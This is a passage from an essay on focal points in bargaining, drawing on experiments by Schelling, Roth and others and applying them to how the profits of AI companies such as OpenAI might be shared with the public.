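| Only the $5 player | Equal tickets and equal expected money | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | Equal tickets and equal expected money | 17% | 26% |

A $20 player who alone knew both prizes could expect $10 from an equal split of the tickets and $4 from an equal split of the expected money, so they had good reason to keep quiet. Crawford reports that most of them did. Many of their partners complained of an unfair deal, but most settled for 50 tickets.

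This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that an equal split can work as a focal point and not just as an expression of fairness. A $20 player who only wanted to be fair would have revealed the prize. The $5 players suspected that equal tickets were unfair and accepted them anyway. Crawford argues that equal tickets were the only equal split both players could work out, and that holding out for something else risked leaving them with nothing.

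The $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they also failed to agree more often when players were unsure what their partners knew. Roth calculates that the two effects cancelled out. Disagreement was most common, at 33 percent, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player didn't, and neither could be sure what the other knew. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the partner's prize was only $5, but the partner couldn't tell this doubt from a bargaining ploy.

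### The same dividend for everyone

An equal dividend from AI could mean several different rules, depending on who receives it and what they share. Sam Altman's proposals have differed on both points. In an early essay, *American Equity*, Altman suggested giving every adult US citizen a yearly share of the country's GDP. The total would start small and eventually reach 10 to 20 percent of GDP.

In 2021, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund in another essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay the fund 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to adult citizens. Altman estimated that within a decade it could pay each adult $13,500 a year. In a conversation that GovAI published as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced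 AI*, he said he expected AI to make cognitive work much cheaper, with "enormous implications" for wages.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a related idea, a public wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens (Fortune, 2026). AI companies would provide some of the initial money. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory", according to Moneywise. The 5 percent stakes that Altman suggested in July would give the government shares in the companies themselves. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at investors' March valuation, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026).

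Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, objects that none of the plans to give the government a stake explains how a citizen would receive any money from it. That is too sweeping if it includes OpenAI's April plan, which mentions direct payments. But much of the argument has been about how large the public's share should be. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told Senator Bernie Sanders in June that the public should own equity in AI companies, but that he couldn't support a 50 percent stake. The two men could agree on a percentage and still disagree about who should benefit and in what form.

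| Proposal | Who would get an equal share | What they would share |
|---|---|---|
| *American Equity* | Adult US citizens | A percentage of GDP |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | Adult US citizens | Shares in large companies, and a land tax |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund, 2026 | US citizens | Returns on the fund's investments |
| Elon Musk's promise, 2026 | Children in America | One SpaceX share each |

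The choice of recipients can change how much each household gets. A couple with three children get twice as much as a person living alone if only adults count, and five times as much if children count too. The idea of a public wealth fund draws on Alaska's oil dividend, which goes to the state's residents, but OpenAI's version would pay citizens. A foreign worker living in the United States could qualify under a residency rule but not a citizenship rule. Under either rule, each recipient would get the same amount, but people in the rest of the world would get nothing.

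Even when the recipients are fixed, equal payments differ from equal gains. Suppose that AI eliminates one person's $60,000-a-year job and leaves a neighbour's income unchanged, and each receives a $13,500 dividend. The neighbour is $13,500 better off, while the person who lost the job is $46,500 worse off. Even giving the whole $27,000 to the person who lost the job would not make the two changes in income equal. Equal payments are like equal tickets, and equal changes in income are like equal expected money. Since it is hard to know how much each person has gained or lost from AI, equal payments may be easier to settle on, just as equal tickets were when players didn't know each other's prizes.

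Instead of money, a government could give everyone the same amount of time on a powerful AI model. That time would be worth more to someone running a software business than to someone with no use for it, unless people could sell what they didn't need.

These choices quickly reduce the match probability. Suppose everyone favours equal shares, but 50 percent of people have adult citizens in mind, 30 percent all citizens and 20 percent all residents. Two people chosen at random have the same group in mind with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If 60 percent of those holding each view would pay the dividend in cash and 40 percent in company shares, two people agree on the form of payment with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. They agree on both points with probability 0.38 × 0.52, or about 0.20.

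## Existing shares, incomes and contributions as a guide to the split

Partners who know what each of them earns, owns or has contributed can use those figures to decide on a split, even if nobody has explained why the figures should matter. If they know nothing about each other, they can hardly do better than an even split. In one of Schelling's problems, giving people two incomes was enough to make most of them choose unequal shares.

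### A joint tax bill

A earns $100 a year and B earns $150, and each knows the other's income. Together they have to pay $25 in tax. Without communicating, each writes down an amount to pay. If the two amounts add up to $25 or more, each pays what he or she wrote. If they fall short, each must pay the full $25, and the tax collectors keep the surplus.

Seven of 10 people in A's position and five of six in B's chose the division in which A pays $10 and B pays $15. An A and a B drawn at random would both have chosen it about 58 percent of the time (7/10 × 5/6). B did better on average by offering $15 than by offering half the total. An offer of $15 reached the $25 total with at least seven of the 10 As. Since B paid $25 when the offers fell short, offering $15 cost at most $18 on average (0.7 × $15 + 0.3 × $25). An offer of $12.50 fell short with those seven As and cost at least $21.25 on average.

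The problem has the same logical structure as dividing $25. Imagine that A and B have each paid $25 already and can share a refund of $25 if they agree how. Someone who would have offered to pay t is now claiming a refund of 25 − t. The two refunds fit within the total if

(25 − t_A) + (25 − t_B) ≤ 25,

which is the same condition as t_A + t_B ≥ 25. So this is the $100 problem again with a smaller sum, yet there almost everyone claimed half. Schelling concluded that merely mentioning the incomes suggested that they were relevant.

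Dividing the same $25 in proportion to income gives opposite results depending on whether people think they are sharing a cost or a gain. When A pays $10 and B pays $15, A is in effect getting $15 of the refund and B $10. If the game had been described as a refund from the start, and the players had shared the refund in proportion to income, A would have got $10 and B $15, leaving A, the poorer player, to pay the larger tax.

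### Why strict proportion beats a graduated rate

Many people believe that high earners should pay a higher rate of tax, so it is a little surprising that a flat rate of 10 percent did so well. Schelling's explanation is that no particular graduated rate is obvious enough to go without saying. The simplest way to make a tax graduated is to exempt some income and tax the rest at a single rate. A and B would then have to guess the same exemption, and each exemption gives a different answer:

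| Rule | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Same rate on all income | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Same rate on income above $20 | $9.52 | $15.48 |
| Same rate on income above $50 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| The richer person pays everything | $0 | $25.00 |

An exemption of zero is the only one people are likely to choose independently. An A who thinks the tax should be graduated, and expects B to think so too, still has no particular number to write down. Uniqueness can't be the whole explanation, because "the richer person pays everything" is also a single, simple rule, and it leaves the two incomes as nearly equal as the tax allows. Presumably few people expected their partner to see it as the normal way to share a tax.

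Proportion has another advantage over most rules: the parties can use it without agreeing on how many of them there are, such as whether to count individuals or households, or companies or their subsidiaries. Suppose A earns $100, B earns $150, and they must split a tax of $25. If B is counted as two people who earn $75 each, they pay $7.50 each under strict proportion, and A still pays $10. Under equal shares, each of the three people pays $8.33, so the two Bs' combined bill rises from $12.50 to $16.67. With proportional shares after a $50 exemption for each person, their combined bill falls from $16.67 to $12.50. In general, if a party with income y is split into parts with incomes y₁ and y₂, the parts together pay T(y₁ + y₂)/Y under strict proportion, where T is the tax and Y is everyone's total income. This equals Ty/Y, the amount the undivided party would have paid.

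The incomes in the problem were also convenient because they gave whole-dollar payments and a rate of exactly 10 percent. With incomes of $110 and $143, A's bill would have been $10.87, and it is doubtful that 12 people out of 16 would have settled on that.

### Too many figures

Schelling also tried a version of the tax problem with more information, including each family's size and spending habits. Most people on both sides then went back to an even split. He gave no counts for this version, so we don't know how large the change was, but the reason is easy to see. If A supports a family of four and B a family of two, their incomes per head are $25 and $75. Taxing them in proportion to income per head would make A pay $6.25 and B $18.75. A player who thinks family size matters has to wonder whether the partner thinks so too, and how the partner would combine it with income. Each new figure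 adds more possible answers, while the even split remains $12.50.

Proportion is therefore most useful when one figure is clearly the relevant one. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in crude splits, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to a single measure like population. Negotiators can talk, so they could in principle agree on a weighted formula, but each can always ask for slightly different weights.

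### Leaving things as they are

The parties may hold different shares before they start to bargain. To test whether people are drawn to an existing arrangement, Schelling gave one player a sheet of paper with an X on it and the other a blank sheet. The first player could leave the X or erase it, and the second could leave the sheet blank or write an X. If exactly one sheet had an X at the end, its holder got $3 and the other player got $2. Otherwise neither got anything.

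This is a battle-of-the-sexes game, like the unequal version of heads or tails. The players win if both leave their sheets alone or if both change them, and the player with the blank sheet prefers that both change them.

| | Second player leaves the sheet blank | Second player writes an X |
|---|---|---|
| **First player keeps the X** | $3, $2 | Nothing |
| **First player erases the X** | Nothing | $2, $3 |

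Eighteen of 22 players with an X kept it, and 14 of 19 players with a blank sheet left it blank. At those rates, a randomly matched pair would win money about 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in the heads-or-tails game. A player with a blank sheet could expect about $1.64 from leaving it blank and 55 cents from writing an X.

Schelling thought the players left the sheets alone because the status quo is more obvious than change. The status quo can also be a good meeting point because there is often only one way to leave things alone and many ways to change them, but that can't explain the result here, since the players had only one way to change the sheets and win. Some players may also have left the paper alone because that took no effort, and the samples are small. But nobody had earned the X or had any right to it, so an existing arrangement can apparently guide people without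 seeming fair.

According to Schelling, people in real bargaining are similarly drawn to whatever arrangement existed before the dispute. Armies, for example, stop at old boundaries regardless of what those boundaries mean now.

### What each party puts in

A contribution seems a better reason for a larger share than an X on a piece of paper. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992), in *An experimental investigation of focal points in coordination and bargaining*, tested this with a pack of four aces and four twos. Each of two players received four cards at random. The four aces together were worth £10, and no other combination was worth anything. Unless one player held all four aces, the two could pool their cards and each claim part of the £10, which they received if their claims came to no more than the total. Isoni and colleagues give the following results:

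| Aces held | Claimed half (£5) | Claimed in proportion to aces | Claimed £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) | Not reported |
| Two | 95% | Same as half | Not reported |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) | 24% |

When the players had two aces each, an equal split and a proportional split both gave each player £5, and almost everyone claimed that amount. When the aces were uneven, only about half claimed £5, so the cards affected what people claimed. But people were much less likely to choose the proportional split than in the tax problem.

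Players were also more likely to claim a proportional share when it gave them less than half than when it gave them more. A third of those with one ace claimed £2.50, but only an eighth of those with three aces claimed £7.50. Some players favoured by a cue in the disc experiment were similarly cautious.

The £6 claims look like a compromise. According to Isoni and colleagues, £6 was the closest round number between £5 and £7.50. It was a poor choice for coordinating. It was too much for the 48 percent of partners who claimed £5, and it left £1.50 unclaimed with the 33 percent who claimed £2.50. Even if all the one-ace players who did not claim £5 had claimed £4 or less, a claim of £6 would have earned only about £3.12 on average. A claim of £5 would have earned at least £4.05, because at least 81 percent of partners claimed £5 or less. Someone who splits the difference between two focal points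 needs a partner who has done the same or who claims unusually little.

Proportional division may have done well with incomes and badly with aces because people are used to paying tax in proportion to income but have no such habit with playing cards. The aces were also dealt by chance, so having three was no achievement. And there is a good argument for equal shares in this game, because three aces are worth nothing without the fourth. Each player's hand therefore adds the same £10 to the value of the other's. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these explanations is right.

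Dividing the gains from AI by contribution means comparing different kinds of inputs. A company needs chips, electricity, data, researchers and money to train a model, and without any one of them it may have no model. The suppliers can't count their contributions the way card players can count aces, because a chip and a researcher's working day have no common unit except the price someone paid for them. If the suppliers use prices, they rely on a division the market has already made.

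### Claims that no longer fit

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2005), Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl studied bargaining between people whose existing claims added up to more than the money available. Those claims no longer determined what anyone would get, but they still affected opening offers, concessions and final agreements.

Suppose a fund has promised one person $60 and another $30, but only $60 is left. Cutting both claims in proportion gives them $40 and $20. Making them bear equal losses of $15 gives them $45 and $15. Ignoring the claims and splitting the money equally gives them $30 each. The first two divisions are both based on the promises, so knowing what was promised isn't enough to decide between them.

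Gächter and Riedl called such claims moral property rights. A person who insists on an old claim may feel the money is theirs, or may only expect the other side to see the claim as the natural starting point.

### A published table of shares

The simplest division of AI companies' profits is the one that already exists, in which owners keep whatever their equity gives them. OpenAI published such a division when it reorganised itself in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's shares were then held as follows:

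| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | 26% |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

All of them now hold the same type of stock, so each gains in proportion to the number of shares they hold. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

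This arrangement replaced a cap on investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors previously had a right only to a share of profits, up to 100 times their original stake, and that anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. In a simplified version, investors take all the profits up to a combined cap of C and the nonprofit takes the rest. From total profits of P, the nonprofit gets P − C under the old rule, or nothing if P is below C, and 0.26P under the new one. The two are equal when P = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. If profits only just reach the cap, the nonprofit does better under the new rule, getting 26 percent instead of nothing. But the change matters most if AI is enormously profitable. At ten times the cap, the nonprofit's share falls from 90 percent to 26, although the warrant could make up some of the difference.

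The parties did not reach the new percentages tacitly. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the company's announcement, mentions nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But now that the percentages exist, shareholders have strong reasons to treat them as settled. Each holder has one number, the numbers add up to 100, and the law enforces them. A shareholder who wanted more than its percentage of a dividend would have to explain why, and every other shareholder could answer with a reason of its own.

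It also helps that the shares are all of one type. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026), a commentary on who owns the AI companies, gives only rough estimates of ownership, partly because investors have used so many kinds of contract. Microsoft originally traded computing power for a share of OpenAI's profits, and Amazon bought notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. Investors with such different rights can disagree about what their existing shares are. OpenAI removed much of that ambiguity when it converted everyone's rights into ordinary stock.

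The percentages change whenever OpenAI raises money, but the existing holders' stakes shrink in proportion. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published by OpenAI in February 2026, announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The investors valued the company at $730 billion before the investment, so they were buying 110/840, or about 13 percent, of it. If nothing else changed, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 22.6 percent and Microsoft's from 27 percent to 23.5 percent, leaving the ratio between them at 26 to 27. By November, SoftBank alone held about 13 percent after investing $64.6 billion in total, as Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports. That month OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), which makes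 each percentage point worth $12.5 billion.

### People who hold no shares

Almost everyone in the world is missing from the table, and the existing division of shares is a much weaker focal point for them. In the X problem, the player with the blank sheet got $2 by accepting the status quo and nothing otherwise, but people without shares get no profits if they accept the existing division, so they lose nothing by asking for more. They may gain from AI in other ways, such as through cheap products, but they would have these whether or not they accepted the shareholders' claim to the profits.

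In the X problem, both players lost if they failed to coordinate, but shareholders keep their shares if they and the public fail to agree on a new division. Property law maintains the existing division, so it can last for a long time even if the public never finds it obvious. However, legislators could change it, and most of the people who vote for them own no part of OpenAI.

Outsiders can also appeal to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That suggests far more beneficiaries than the company's shareholders, and the Foundation is supposed to use its stake to benefit the others too. Taylor valued that stake at about $130 billion, or roughly $16 for each person alive, and announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. People outside the company have no right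 to any particular part of this money. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that the Foundation's holdings had reached about $167 billion by the end of 2025 and that it gave about $41 million in grants that year. The grants were about 0.025 percent of its assets, though it had held the new shares for only two months and has since hired more staff.

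People might also invoke the old profit cap, under which the nonprofit would have received most of the profits from an extreme success. Gächter and Riedl's results suggest that a claim can keep influencing people after it no longer holds.

If the public did get a stake, existing shares could still guide how shareholders split the resulting dilution. Suppose OpenAI issued new shares to a government, amounting to 5 percent of the enlarged company. Every existing holding would shrink by a twentieth, so the Foundation's 26 percent would become 24.7 percent and Microsoft's 27 percent would become 25.65 percent. The shareholders would have a ready-made way to divide the dilution among themselves, but their existing shares would give them no reason to choose 5 percent over 4 or 7.

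## Round numbers and splitting the difference

If shareholders had to give up part of a company, 5 percent would have a small advantage over 4 or 7 because it is a rounder number. Negotiators often settle on round numbers, even when a lot of money is at stake and roundness seems a poor reason for choosing a share. Easy arithmetic is not the only reason they do this.

### Why a retreat stops at a round number

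Schelling imagined a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent and has to concede. The negotiator can hold firm at 50 percent, but after a retreat to 49 percent the other side will expect further concessions, even though the two positions are worth almost the same amount of money.

As long as both parties would gain from a deal, each would rather concede a little more than lose it, and the other usually knows this. So neither can defend a position by threatening to walk away, and each needs some other way to convince the other that they will stop conceding. A person holding out for 50 percent can at least argue that there is no other obvious place to stop. If they accept 49 because one point isn't worth losing the deal over, they have no good reason to refuse 48.

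Fifty percent is an especially good place to stop because it is an equal split as well as a round number, as in the 50–50 agreements between oil companies and Middle Eastern governments. Most round numbers are only round, and there are 19 multiples of 5 between 0 and 100, so roundness is more useful once the offers are close together. If one side offers 3.8 percent and the other asks for 6.1, 5 is the only multiple of 5 between them, whereas there are five between 12 and 38.

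The amounts that people round off can be trivial. Schelling's example was a car salesman who quotes a "rock-bottom" price of $2,507.63 and so practically invites the customer to knock off the $7.63. But at OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion, rounding a stake from 5.3 percent down to 5 percent would take $3.75 billion off its value.

### Round prices for houses

People often agree on a round price for a house, even though it is one of the largest bargains most of them ever make. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found sharp spikes in American sale prices at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. They concluded that neither convenience nor sellers' list prices could easily explain the pattern. Englmaier, Roider and colleagues (2023), in *Round-Number Effects in Real Estate Prices*, reported that homes sold at round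 prices had rarely been listed at them. Sellers often advertise a price just below a round number, such as $499,000, so the round prices mostly emerged during bargaining.

Englmaier and colleagues repeated the analysis with 5.38 million German property sales from 2003 to 2022. They modelled the number of sales at each price as a smooth curve, plus an extra amount for each kind of round number. For homes sold at €400,000, which is round in all four of the ways they tested, the model gives these figures:

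| Part of the prediction | Home sales at €400,000 |
|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1,617 |
| Extra for a multiple of 5,000 | 2,992 |
| Extra for a multiple of 10,000 | 2,845 |
| Extra for a multiple of 25,000 | 786 (not statistically significant) |
| Extra for a multiple of 50,000 | 2,887 |

The extra sales total 9,510, or 588 percent more than the smooth curve alone predicts. If people were only rounding to the nearest €5,000 for convenience, they would have no reason to favour €400,000 over €395,000.

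The weak effect of 25,000 contrasts with the United States, where prices do cluster at multiples of that number. Englmaier and colleagues suggest that Americans are more used to thinking in quarters. For example, the dollar has a quarter coin and the euro has no equivalent. Which numbers count as round therefore depends partly on who is bargaining.

Experience weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Among people who bought a flat to live in, 35.5 percent paid a multiple of €5,000. Among those who bought one to rent out, who are presumably more experienced, about 25 percent did. If prices were spread evenly over whole thousands, the figure would be 20 percent.

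Homes that sold at round prices cost 2 to 7 percent more than their characteristics predicted. Some buyers may have raised their offers to the next round number, but these homes may also have had attractive features that the data didn't record.

### Meeting in the middle

Once each side has named a figure, the midpoint between the two figures stands out as well. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, studied complete records of offers and counter-offers in seven very different settings. They asked how far each new offer moved from a party's own last offer towards the other side's:

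concession = (new offer − own last offer) / (other side's last offer − own last offer)

If a seller asks $200, a buyer offers $160 and the seller comes down to $180, the concession is (180 − 200)/(160 − 200) = 0.5, and the seller has split the difference. In every setting, offers clustered at a concession of exactly one-half.

| Setting | Offers studied | Offers that split the difference | Extra chance of acceptance, in percentage points |
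|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, between businesses | 33,356 | 18% | 12.0 |
| Insurance injury claims | 208,463 | 4% | 21.9 |
| Spanish TV game show | 714 | 14% | 15.1 |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 2,986 | 19% | 5.7 (not significant) |
| Homes in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 15.8 (not significant) |
| Trade tariffs, 1950–51 | 46,985 | 17% | 6.8 |
| eBay | 9,789,903 | 12% | 8.5 |

The last column compares even splits with other offers after allowing for the size of the concession and the round of bargaining. Outside the rickshaw and housing data, people were more likely to accept an exact split than an offer slightly better for them, so the generosity of the offer can't explain the difference. A later version of the study, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), adds that even splits are less likely to make the other side quit.

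However, most offers in all seven settings were not even splits, so splitting the difference is a common habit but not a rule that bargainers can count on. People may also offer to split the difference when they sense that the other side is ready to agree. The rickshaw study partly addresses this, because some passengers read their offers from a script and couldn't choose when to offer an even split. Drivers still seemed more likely to accept the scripted offers that happened to fall halfway.

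Splitting the difference between two offers usually divides the gain unequally. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 for a bicycle and the seller would take as little as $40. The seller asks $100, the buyer offers $50, and they settle on $75. The buyer gains $45 and the seller gains $35, but neither can know this because each knows only their own limit. Keniston and colleagues argue that the gap between the last two rejected offers is the best estimate of the gain that both sides can see, so half of that gap seems fair. Roth's players likewise divided lottery tickets equally because they didn't know each other's prizes.

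Keniston and colleagues also show that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when neither side knows the other's limit. But there are infinitely many other equilibria, and their proof is easy to adapt to offers that divide the gap 60–40. As in the $100 problem, self-interest alone doesn't single out the midpoint.

### Openings of 5 and 50

The midpoint depends entirely on the opening offers. Suppose an AI company offers the public 5 percent of its shares and a government asks for 50, which are roughly the two positions in the American debate. The midpoint is (5 + 50)/2 = 27.5 percent. Each side can move it by half a point for every point it adds to or takes off its opening:

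| Company opens at | Government opens at | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |

If the company offers 5 percent, a government that wants 50 and expects to split the difference should open at 95. The company has much less room to exaggerate. It can't offer less than nothing, so it can lower the midpoint by only 2.5 points, while the government could raise it by up to 25 by demanding 100 percent instead of 50.

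The order of the offers also matters if the parties keep splitting the difference between the last two. If the company opens with 5 and the government replies with 50, the next offers are 27.5, 38.75, 33.125 and so on, approaching 35. If the government opens with 50 and the company replies with 5, the next offers are 27.5, 16.25, 21.875 and so on, approaching 20. The offers approach one-third of the first opening plus two-thirds of the second, so each party does better by opening second.

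The parties could dispute even what "halfway" means. The company could say that the government is demanding ten times its own offer and that both should move by the same factor, which gives √(5 × 50), or about 15.8 percent. The ordinary midpoint, 27.5 percent, is far more familiar, but it is an awkward number, and the parties might well move from there to 25 or 30 percent. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, the difference between 25 and 30 percent is $62.5 billion.

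In practice, people are less willing to meet an extreme opening halfway. Keniston and colleagues found that the third offer was less likely to be an even split when the buyer's figure was a very small fraction of the seller's. In the game show, rickshaw and housing data, even splits were most common when the lower figure was about 60 to 90 percent of the higher one. With openings of 5 and 50, the lower figure is only 10 percent of the higher. People claiming insurance for injuries often open with exorbitant demands, and insurers seldom offer half. A government that opened at 95 might therefore get no offer to split the difference.

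### One percent for postwar relief

During the Second World War, the Allied governments had to decide how much each would contribute to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which helped countries that the war had devastated. Schelling reports that they considered many different formulas and ended up with a flat 1 percent of gross national product, which is about as simple a formula and as round a number as they could have chosen.

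It was also the formula the United States preferred. Schelling thought this strengthened the example about as much as it weakened it. American influence alone might explain the result, but influential countries also need a proposal they can defend. If the Americans had wanted 0.8 percent, another government could have asked why not 0.9, whereas 1 percent was both what they wanted and an obvious place to stop. One case can't show how much influence and roundness each contributed.

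### A famous number that most donors miss

The best-known number in foreign aid, 0.7 percent, also began as 1 percent. According to the OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*, the World Council of Churches suggested in 1958 that 1 percent of rich countries' income should go to developing countries, counting both private money and government aid. The main donors accepted the target during the 1960s, but governments couldn't control private investment. In 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted a target of 0.7 percent of national product for official aid alone, which donors were to reach by the mid-1970s.

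Hardly anyone would guess the aid target of 0.7 percent of national income without having heard it before. It stands out because governments have endorsed it repeatedly for more than fifty years, though they mostly don't meet it. According to the OECD (2026), official aid from the main donors fell from 0.34 percent of their combined national income in 2024 to 0.26 percent in 2025. The 2025 total was $174.3 billion, while 0.7 percent would have been about $469 billion.

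Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Britain, which wrote the target into law with its *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015), did not. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, projects aid at 0.23 percent of national income in 2026 and 0.21 percent by 2028.

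The explanatory notes to the British law overstate the UN resolution by describing it as a commitment by all economically advanced countries. In the wording quoted by Development Initiatives, each country is asked only to use its "best efforts", and the United States said at the time that it did not subscribe to specific targets.

A more basic problem is that donors lose little by falling short. In the $100 problem, a player who ignores the obvious split risks getting nothing. A government that gives 0.3 percent instead of 0.7 keeps the difference, whether or not its neighbours meet the target. Giving 0.7 percent is therefore not an equilibrium for governments that care only about their own budgets, even if they all know the target. A pledge to share AI gains would have the same weakness if companies could ignore it without losing anything.

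Donors can also leave a famous number alone and change what counts towards it. The cost of hosting refugees in donor countries made up 13.2 percent of official aid in 2025. Since 2018, the headline figures have counted the gift element of a loan instead of the cash that changes hands. For 2025, this method made Japan's aid 19.9 percent higher than a cash count would have, and Canada's 28.5 percent lower.

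### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They called this promise the Windfall Clause. A company would find it cheap to sign early, while such profits were still unlikely and nobody knew who would earn them. The percentage would rise with the company's profits, measured against the output of the whole world economy. The proposal included this illustrative schedule:

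| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It gives away nothing from the first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $1 trillion. It therefore gives away $9 billion plus $200 billion, a total of $209 billion, or about 10.5 percent of its profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would give away only $1 billion, or 0.5 percent.

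A 5 percent stake in these companies would entitle the public to $100 billion and $10 billion of those profits, respectively. The clause would give the public more than the stake only if a company's profit exceeded about $1.27 trillion. Like OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns, the clause is meant for extreme success.

The numbers in the schedule are all round, but companies drawing up such a clause would have to agree on six of them, three thresholds and three rates, as well as on how to measure profit and who should receive the money. If two companies choosing independently had an 80 percent chance of matching on each number, they would match on all six only about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). The graduated taxes in Schelling's income problem had the same defect.

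The Windfall Clause remains a proposal, and the companies' offers in 2026 were simpler. Anthropic's pledge and the donation that OpenAI has discussed with the White House are each a single percentage of a company's shares. Simplicity may have mattered less than the fact that shares are worth something as soon as a company gives them away, whereas a windfall pledge might never pay anything.

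## Precedents and how they spread

A company deciding what percentage to give away and an official deciding what to ask for can both look at what another company has already given. If each side expects the other to start from that figure, proposing a different one risks a breakdown, even if the figure is unfair or poorly calculated. When they settle on it, the next negotiators have one more reason to expect the same figure.

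The new case may differ from the old one in ways that would justify a different share. Copying the old figure spares the parties from having to agree on how much each difference is worth, when each would want to count only the differences in its own favour.

### Teaching people what to expect

People sometimes copy an old agreement because they feel entitled to it. Experimenters can reduce this problem by creating the precedents themselves. Roth and Schoumaker did so with 30 students, who each bargained over 100 lottery tickets in 25 rounds. One player in each pair had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize. As in Roth's earlier games, the two obvious agreements were an equal split of the tickets and equal expected winnings, which meant 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player.

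Both players stated a demand at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each player then chose whether to repeat their own demand or accept the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, they got nothing.

The best choice at that point depends on what the partner is likely to do. Suppose the $40 player has asked for 50 tickets and the $10 player for 80. Accepting the partner's demand gives the $40 player 20 tickets for certain. Repeating the original demand gives 50 tickets if the partner gives way and none if the partner also repeats. If q is the chance that the partner repeats, then repeating is better when 50(1 − q) > 20, or q < 0.6. For the $10 player, the condition is 80(1 − q) > 50, or q < 0.375. A player should therefore give way after learning that partners never back down, and insist after learning that they always do.

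For the first 15 rounds, 20 of the students played a computer, though they thought they were playing people. In one group of ten, the computer was programmed to teach the 20–80 split. The $40 players faced a partner who demanded at least 75 tickets and never gave way, while the $10 players faced one who would settle for 20. In a second group, the computer taught the 50–50 split by holding firm against the $10 players and yielding to the $40 players. The remaining ten students, the control group, played each other. In the last ten rounds, all the students played members of their own group and could see how each partner had behaved in rounds 11 to 15.

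| Group | $40 player's average tickets when the pair agreed | Disagreements in 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Taught 20–80 | 27.3 | 9 |
| Control | 43.2 | 15 |
| Taught 50–50 | 49.7 | 9 |

All three groups had the same prizes and rules, yet the differences between them persisted for ten rounds. In the group that had learned 50–50, 32 of the 41 agreements were exactly 50–50. The 20–80 lesson worked less well, perhaps because the students had arrived expecting something closer to an equal split, as the control group's results suggest. Each group had only five players of each kind. Players could also draw on both their own experience and their partners' records, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the other.

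Some precedents don't last. Binmore and colleagues used practice games against a computer to steer some groups towards an equal split, but those groups later drifted away from it. The researchers steered other groups towards one of three unequal divisions, which offered more tickets in total than the equal split.

| Division the computer taught | Number of groups | Average of the groups' median claims at the end |
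|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.1 | 5 | 6.7 and 3.5 |
| 6.8 and 3.4 | 3 | 7.6 and 3.2 |
| 8.4 and 2.9 | 3 | 8.3 and 3.0 |
| 9.9 and 2.1 | 5 | 8.5 and 2.8 |

The game had 12 exact equilibria, ranging from 6.3–3.6 to 9.3–2.5, not counting those where both players asked for far too much. The equal division and the most unequal one both lay outside that range, and the groups that had learned them moved away. When the real games began, a typical player could gain only about half a ticket, worth 5 cents, by changing their claim, but that was enough to undo a precedent that wasn't an equilibrium. Where groups stopped within the range still depended on where they started. Those that began with the equal division mostly stopped near the lower end, while those that began with 9.9–2.1 stopped much higher.

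The players' screens marked the claim that would have earned the most against the other players' latest claims, which may have encouraged players to look for small gains. But five more groups learned the equal division without this marking, and they moved at least as far from that division.

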